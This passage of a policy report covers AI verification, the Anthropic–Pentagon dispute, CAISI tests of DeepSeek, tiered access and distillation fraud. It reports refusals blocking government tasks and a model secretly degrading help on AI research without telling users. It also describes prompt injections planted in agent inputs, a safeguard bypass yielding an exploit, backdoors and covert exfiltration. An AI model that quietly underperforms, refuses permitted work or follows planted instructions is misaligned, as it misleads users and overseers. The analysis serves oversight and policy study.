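| Interviews with staff | That accomplices cannot lie convincingly | Precedents in other fields | Agreed access to the staff |
| National intelligence | The agency, since others cannot easily check its evidence | Intelligence agencies | A way to convince third parties |

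The technical layers could give more precise answers, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could introduce the other three layers sooner, but these depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that employees will want firm protection before they talk.

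Several layers of verification are harder to defeat than one, but they may share weaknesses. For example, interception devices and sensors would probably both need a separate, trusted group of computers to analyse their results, so someone who compromised those computers could undermine both layers.

### A data centre that both sides trust

A developer that sends its weights to a checker's computers risks theft, and a checker that uses the developer's computers risks getting a false result. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from the same year by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using a shared data centre that both sides have inspected. Special equipment in the developer's own data centre would record evidence of the work done there, and the shared centre would check that evidence without revealing the developer's secrets.

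For the ministry's developer, this would mean publishing checksums during training and sending the original weights and data for a few randomly chosen intervals to the shared centre. The centre would rerun those intervals and report only whether they matched. Both sides would have to trust the centre's hardware, software and physical security, and the developer would need to be sure that only the result could leave the centre.

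Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing using the means available when they wrote, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

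Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have since designed some of the recording equipment (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Their gateway would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute checksums of the data passing through. It would also overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, would let each side watch the other's equipment, so the two sides would not have to agree on a processor that both trust.

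The checker could later ask for the data behind a random selection of checksums. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The developer would have to keep all the original data for as long as the checker might ask for it.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. Nobody has yet tested the complete design on real hardware. They also found that a developer could leak information by hiding it in the small random variations in a model's answers. They estimate that this could carry a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity in less than three days.

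Exactly repeatable calculations would close much of that leak and make reruns easier to compare. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. This is encouraging because earlier demonstrations of exact repetition in training used far smaller models.

The gateway would record which data entered the building, but not which data the developer used for training. To check the developer's claim, the shared centre would still need the training record and a selection of reruns.

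### Undeclared runs and harmful data

Even if every rerun matched, the developer might have trained a second model that it never mentioned. Electricity use could reveal this training, because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculation together, making a data centre's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

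On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator claimed to be only running models and did nothing to disguise the training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it. That hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train to the same standard by 93% to 267%. These are good results for such a simple instrument, though real data centres may be noisier than simulated ones. Checkers also cannot meter a data centre they do not know about.

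A hidden training run is a bigger problem for a government that wants to enforce a treaty than for the ministry, which only needs to know about the model it uses. Provable inference could eventually show that the model's answers came from the same weights that the checker examined.

Harmful data are harder to deal with when the developer has declared them. If a spy slips poisoned documents into the dataset before training, the developer will list them honestly and every rerun will reproduce their effect, so the checker will confirm that the model learned from exactly the data in the record. A fixed list stops the developer from quietly removing the documents later and gives investigators something to search. But investigators would still have to recognise the harmful documents, and one that praises the construction firm may look like any other.

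## Cases: governments deciding whether a developer can be trusted

Governments have had to decide which developers to trust even though most of these methods are not ready. In 2025 and 2026 the United States excluded one of its own developers from defence work, published tests of Chinese models and began reviewing new models before release. A large government can investigate far more than the ministry's official can, so she may be inclined to follow such decisions, but whether she should depends on the evidence behind each one.

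### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

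Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with a more permissive usage policy than the commercial model. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude on a new internal platform and asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, concerning autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

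Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose so broad a ban.

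The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
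| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to reply first, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
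| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Both laws also require the Pentagon to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, no company had been publicly designated under section 3252 before this dispute.

Lin found that the designation in her case was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that section 3252 did not cover what Anthropic had done. The appeals court rejected all of Anthropic's arguments against the other designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but the majority thought that section 4713 did not require one.

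### The power to alter a model secretly

Under Secretary Emil Michael explained the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The claim about changes during an operation failed in the California case. Once Anthropic has given Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

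The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it, so that it followed the company's moral views. This is technically plausible, since tests can miss a hidden trigger. Lin observed that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why its own tests would be inadequate. The Pentagon could have cited research on hidden behaviours, but that research applies to every developer's models. To justify singling out Anthropic, it needed evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to tamper with a model.

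It pointed to a loss of trust. Anthropic had refused the contract terms, criticised the Pentagon in the press and, according to Michael, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The best argument for treating the refusal as a warning sign is that a company with strong moral objections to some uses of its model has a motive to build hidden restrictions into it, which an indifferent supplier lacks.

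A developer that planned to sabotage the Pentagon would have done better to accept the terms and keep its access. Anthropic instead openly named the uses it objected to and put a large contract at risk. Its refusal was therefore a costly signal and, if anything, a reason to think secret sabotage less likely.

The government's other dealings with Anthropic also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court considered the continued cooperation limited and was not persuaded by it.

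### The power to refuse openly

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that section 4713 covers anyone who manipulates a product so as to deny or disrupt its use, and that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product works. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic might deceive anyone. Katsas did not doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but in his view the law applies regardless of a supplier's motive.

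This is a stronger argument than Michael's. If a missile-defence system stops working because its model has refused an instruction, the developer's announcing its principles in advance doesn't make the people it was protecting any safer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

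There was little evidence that Claude Gov would do this. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. In the best-documented case, from 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The majority also relied on a dispute over an overseas military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Even so, a commander would reasonably want to settle what a contract permits before an operation starts.

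Lin wrote that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon, while Katsas wrote that it could do so through training. These statements can both be right, because Anthropic cannot access a model it has already delivered but could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon would then have to find the new refusals in its tests or keep using the old model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, which concern sabotage and malice, and concluded that Congress meant subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor who enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in or risk being designated a national security threat.

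Examples that lawyers have since given support her worry about the law's reach. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" the product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. If the law covers almost any supplier with some control over its product, outsiders can learn little from a designation about how dangerous a particular supplier is.

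Anthropic had also argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended its contracts. The majority replied that ending them for the same stated security reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much, and noted reports that its valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could remove Claude entirely rather than undertake a slow and uncertain review of every system that used it. Avoiding that review is a practical reason for removing Claude everywhere, but it does not show that every use was dangerous.

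The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

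Such requests usually fail. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation remains in force. In California, Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the other designation, and there had been no further action in that case by October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

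### What governments know about DeepSeek

Governments acted on DeepSeek much faster. The Chinese company's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority had ordered it blocked, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices. Several other US states and South Korean ministries imposed similar restrictions.

Governments' decisions about DeepSeek mainly concerned its app and website, which send users' requests to the company. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored this data in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Governments could identify this risk without testing the model, and the same reasoning applies to any company that keeps its customers' data in China. Neither the policy nor the law shows that Chinese intelligence had read anyone's requests.

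Other evidence was specific to DeepSeek. The security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats that was open to anyone on the internet. This suggests carelessness, which would give a ministry good reason to avoid the app wherever DeepSeek was based.

Neither problem has much to do with the model's weights, which anyone can download and run without sending requests to DeepSeek. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models by running their weights on its own servers. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

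One set of tests measured how easily someone could make a model act against its user. Testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those running leading American models. In the simulation, some agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When the testers made openly harmful requests using a common method of getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

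The hijacking result should interest the ministry most, because its model will read contractors' reports, and a contractor could hide an instruction in one to recommend its own bid. A model that readily follows such instructions is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This finding does relate to the developer's country, because China's rules on public AI services cover political content. But a slant that the law encourages and ordinary tests reveal is different from a secret loyalty, and CAISI did not report finding a backdoor.

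The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model achieved similar results to DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower average cost. These results are reasons to buy a different product, but they are not evidence of whether DeepSeek is honest.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, so it is not a neutral tester. The commerce secretary used its results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The comparison may also have favoured the American models that CAISI accessed through commercial services, since a service can include filters that downloaded weights lack. But CAISI published its methods, and other researchers can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat many of the tests. This makes its claims easier to check than the reasons for a ban based on confidential advice.

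CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones. The model censored its answers heavily in Chinese and much less in English. A ministry that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship, and one that took DeepSeek's results as typical of Chinese models would have expected more censorship in English than Kimi K2 Thinking showed.

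None of these tests can show whether the Chinese government might make a developer hide something in a model. That fear comes from the government's power over companies. A ministry may still decide that the risk is too high to use the model for traffic signals. If so, it should cite the government's power over the developer as the reason, and not present weak safeguards as evidence of a plot.

The same reasoning applies to American developers. Hegseth threatened to use a federal law to make Anthropic supply Claude on terms it had rejected. A foreign ministry that worries about what the Chinese government could demand of DeepSeek should also ask what the US government could demand of an American supplier. The answers may differ greatly, since American companies can challenge such orders in court, as Anthropic challenged its designation.

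### Review before release

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the NSA to design a framework for giving the US government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, as it is under the later White House accord. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews are reasonable for models that could help with cyberattacks. But she objects that a developer cannot tell whether its model needs a review, how long one can last or how to challenge the result. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, access was limited for two weeks. She estimates that about 100 organisations had access under the government's process, but nobody has published how they were chosen.

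Semafor makes the case for secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide yet because nobody can certify that a model is safe. The main benefit is an early look at what new models can do, which could help with cyber defence and attack. Publishing the government's findings might give that advantage away. Secrecy can also make a test harder to cheat on.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions and detailed findings, but not the rules. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published the technical thresholds that determined which products were controlled, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants similar thresholds for AI, a fixed time limit after which the developer may release its model, written reasons for restrictions, a right of appeal and annual statistics on outcomes.

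De Mooy proposes using a compute threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of what a model can do, because the threshold misses models made more dangerous by later training that uses little compute. Under this proposal, developers could predict whether they would face a review without learning how to pass it.

A published summary would also make the reviews more useful to other customers. If the official hears that a model has passed a secret review, she does not know what the government tested for. It may have tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks but not whether it is loyal to a construction firm. According to Politico's sources, as cited by Semafor, the vetting would cover only the most advanced products from US developers. A cheaper or foreign model could therefore lack a government review only because none was required.

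Outsiders may also have less evidence than before. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the government has ended its best source of publicly checkable evidence just as it began collecting more evidence in private.

In a far more drastic intervention during the same period, an export-control order suspended Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days by De Mooy's count, or 18 by others'. She writes that customers learned with no warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier without published criteria or a defined route to reinstatement. Customers could not tell from the suspension alone whether the government had found a flaw in the models, worried about who was using them or wanted something else from Anthropic.

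If the ministry's traffic-signal software had depended on one of those models, the ministry would have needed another supplier for the roughly three weeks of the suspension, even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong.

### Fair procedure and retaliation

Giving a developer a chance to answer is fairer and also improves the evidence. The Pentagon believed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. Mondaq reports that Lin thought the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding if anyone had asked beforehand. It took a lawsuit for the government to drop the claim.

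The appeals court thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to act quickly. War with Iran began within days of the dispute. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon considered Anthropic's response and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. The majority found that hearing from the company earlier would not have changed the outcome, according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

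That may be true, but Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and officials rarely find it easy to reverse themselves after that. He had also allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests that it could have taken a few days to ask Anthropic how its technology worked. The six months does not prove that the urgency was false, because replacing a model takes time even when the danger is real.

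The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety and had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits, and concluded that the refusal to sign had caused the designation. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had also tolerated the usage restrictions for two years and had raised no supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

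The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei refused the terms in a public statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and tied it to the contract, which supports the majority. But if the contract was the only issue, Michael had no need to treat press statements as evidence of a security risk, and criticising a customer in the press does not make a company more able to hide a backdoor.

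If a government even appears to retaliate against a developer for stating its limits, other developers may conclude that stating theirs openly is dangerous, which could leave customers worse informed. A developer could sign a contract for all lawful uses and train its model to refuse some of them without saying so publicly. Its customers would then discover the refusals one at a time, possibly when they most needed the model to work.

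### Unreliable suppliers and hostile ones

An unreliable supplier may fail to provide what a customer needs, while a hostile one is trying to harm the customer and will hide it. Lawfare drew roughly this distinction soon after Hegseth's announcement, arguing that Claude raised real concerns about reliability from the government's point of view but that the designation had serious legal problems.

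A customer can do a lot about unreliability. Suppose the ministry wants a model to analyse footage from number-plate cameras, and the developer prohibits tracking individuals. The official can ask for a list of prohibited uses and of tasks the model has learned to refuse. She can also test the model on the ministry's ordinary requests. If it refused 1% of them at random, 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal. She can repeat the test on each new version and keep the old one until the new one passes.

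The same 300 requests would probably not reveal a rare trigger that a hostile developer had hidden in its model. The ministry also could not rely on the developer's list of restrictions. It would have to keep the developer's models out of its systems, including versions that a reseller had renamed or adapted, and check any work the models had already done for tampering.

The Pentagon applied a designation meant for hostile suppliers to Anthropic, whose restrictions it already knew. It had good reason not to build weapons around a model whose developer might object to their use, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. But the official should treat the designation as evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than Anthropic would accept, not that Claude contains something hidden. She may want different limits from either of them.

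## Open release and controlled access: arguments and evidence

Whether the official can set her own limits depends on how the developer releases the model. If the ministry downloads the weights, its own staff decide which uses to allow, but if it rents access, the developer decides and can change that decision later.

### From closed use to open weights

| Form of release | The developer can | A user can | An outside checker can |
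|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Watch all use and stop it at any time | Do nothing, unless employed there | See only what the developer shows |
| Access for vetted customers | Screen applicants, monitor requests and withdraw access | Use abilities that the public version refuses | Test those abilities, once approved |
| Public service | Filter and monitor requests, and change or withdraw the model | Use the model within the developer's limits | Test the answers but not examine the weights |
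| Open weights | Neither monitor private use nor take the model back | Run, alter and keep the model | Examine the weights and repeat tests on an identical copy |

Vetted access and public services are both forms of structured access, in which people use a model under certain conditions without getting its weights. A developer can offer structured access and also release the weights, as DeepSeek does with its chatbot and downloadable models. If a developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret, a checker can study the finished model without knowing how the developer trained it.

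### How tiered access worked in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it restricted access because the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos later took only 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a known flaw in Windows.

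In June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted customers. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passed requests on risky topics to a weaker one. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. Anthropic kept this arrangement in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer pair that works the same way.

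OpenAI began a similar scheme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it planned to give only a handful of partners the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The public version would review code for security flaws but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. By the end of November, OpenAI also offered Astra with fewer refusals to organisations approved for the upper tier of its Daybreak programme.

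| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
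| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work; Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing, with fewer refusals from Astra |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the checks applicants face. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm with no recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and provide evidence such as a client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can verify with the issuer, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Every tier prohibits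 extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Applicants must also attest to Anthropic that they have good security controls in place, including background checks on staff for the upper two tiers. Anthropic therefore verifies who its customers are more thoroughly than how they behave, and the ministry is in the same position with its developer.

The tiers can greatly change what a model will do. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all the refusals in this test must have come from the model's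 training.

The ministry could probably get approval to use Defense Access to find vulnerabilities in its traffic-signal software, since Anthropic says that tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure. It could not simply use its reseller's access, because Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers and OpenAI forbids approved organisations to share Daybreak with their customers.

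### What an identity check establishes

An identity check ties an account to a person or company, but somebody else may be using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a key that lets software use Claude, then used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires customers to replace such keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week, and the thieves would have needed another to continue.

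Insiders and suppliers can also let people past the checks. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly got into Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

Customers do not have to join these programmes to use the public models. Developers could ask everyone for a passport, which would make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. But determined fraudsters buy stolen card details and hijacked accounts, and honest users would have to let a company link their names to everything they ask its model. Dissidents and whistleblowers might reasonably stay away. It seems fairer to demand more proof for access to more dangerous abilities. Developers can also tighten checks where they find the most abuse, as Anthropic did for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups.

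### Fraudulent accounts and copied models

Some of the largest frauds that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported had a commercial purpose. Both companies say that Chinese competitors are distilling their models without permission. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that people linked to DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions through disguised third-party routes, according to a memo described by Seetharaman and Arámburo for Reuters. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Later in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000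 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In September Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times February's total for all three companies. Better detection may explain some of the rise.

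Accounts like these can look ordinary one at a time. Moonshot allegedly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that thousands of requests from one account, or a sudden wave of new accounts, can expose copiers. Six requests a day from an account would not, so the developer has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or the timing of their requests. Klein admits that stopping the practice completely is very hard, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC interview.

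Both accusers have a commercial interest in being believed, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports to China, a link noted in a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its own logs, which outsiders cannot examine, though it says industry partners confirmed some of its findings. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC.

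According to Just Security, China's apparent efficiency clearly did not come from engineering alone. But in July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Two competitors have described similar methods in some detail, so large-scale copying probably did happen. However, how much the copying improved the copiers' models cannot be determined from the number of exchanges.

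That uncertainty matters more now that the US treasury secretary has threatened sanctions against companies he finds guilty of distillation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out that the complaints are ironic because Anthropic trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. Someone other than the accuser should check the logs before a government punishes any company.

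### The case for openness

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sometimes used Claude to answer questions customers had sent to its Kimi model, passing their data to an American company without their knowledge. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers' requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that this traffic included working login details for a Russian government database. Both companies publish open-weight models. A ministry that ran one of them on its own machines could have checked which model it was using and kept its documents in-house.

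A provider can also run the model it promised but make it perform worse without telling users. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came out, it deliberately gave poorer help with some AI research without informing the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. After an outcry, Anthropic changed the rule, so the model now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user either way. Customers who hold their own copy of an open-weight model don't have to rely on the developer to disclose such changes, because nobody else can alter that copy.

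Independent researchers benefit for the same reason, as CAISI's repeatable tests of DeepSeek showed. The developer of a closed model may update it before anyone can repeat a researcher's test. Open weights also help competition, since several providers can sell the same model and customers can switch providers without learning a different model's quirks.

Controlled access also gives developers power over other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company that a developer turns away may have to defend itself with weaker tools than its competitors have. Governments can have the same problem. The South African publication TechCentral observes that African countries would have no say in the American testing body that Hassabis proposed, even though that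 body could decide which models reach them.

The export-control order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not have switched off a model that a ministry had already downloaded. But the largest open-weight models need expensive chips, and a ministry without them would still depend on a supplier to rent them.

### The case for control

That shutdown is also an argument for keeping weights closed, because no authority can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. TechCentral reports that the order came after Amazon researchers got round one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote an exploit. Whether or not the order was an overreaction, it could work because Anthropic still had the only copies that customers could reach.

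Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. The filters a developer runs around its service do not come with the weights, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The refusals that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate at 2% would therefore offer much less protection if OpenAI released the model's weights.

Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and used Claude to rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic could see the requests, cut the group off and share what it had learned with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, investigators would have had to trace the group from its victims.

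But the group had already attacked its victims by the time Anthropic intervened, so closed access made the campaign easier to detect but did not prevent it. Anthropic also says that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or Mythos models. This may mean that those models' safeguards work, but it is weak evidence, because Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and a developer can count only the misuse it notices.

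### How much protection control buys

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, the additional harm that open release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. For instance, if a criminal can get a convincing phishing email from a closed chatbot, an open model that writes the same email adds little risk, and existing spam filters may stop both.

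Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June. It argued that the flaw in its safeguard was less serious than the government thought, and showed that competitors' less capable models could do the same things.

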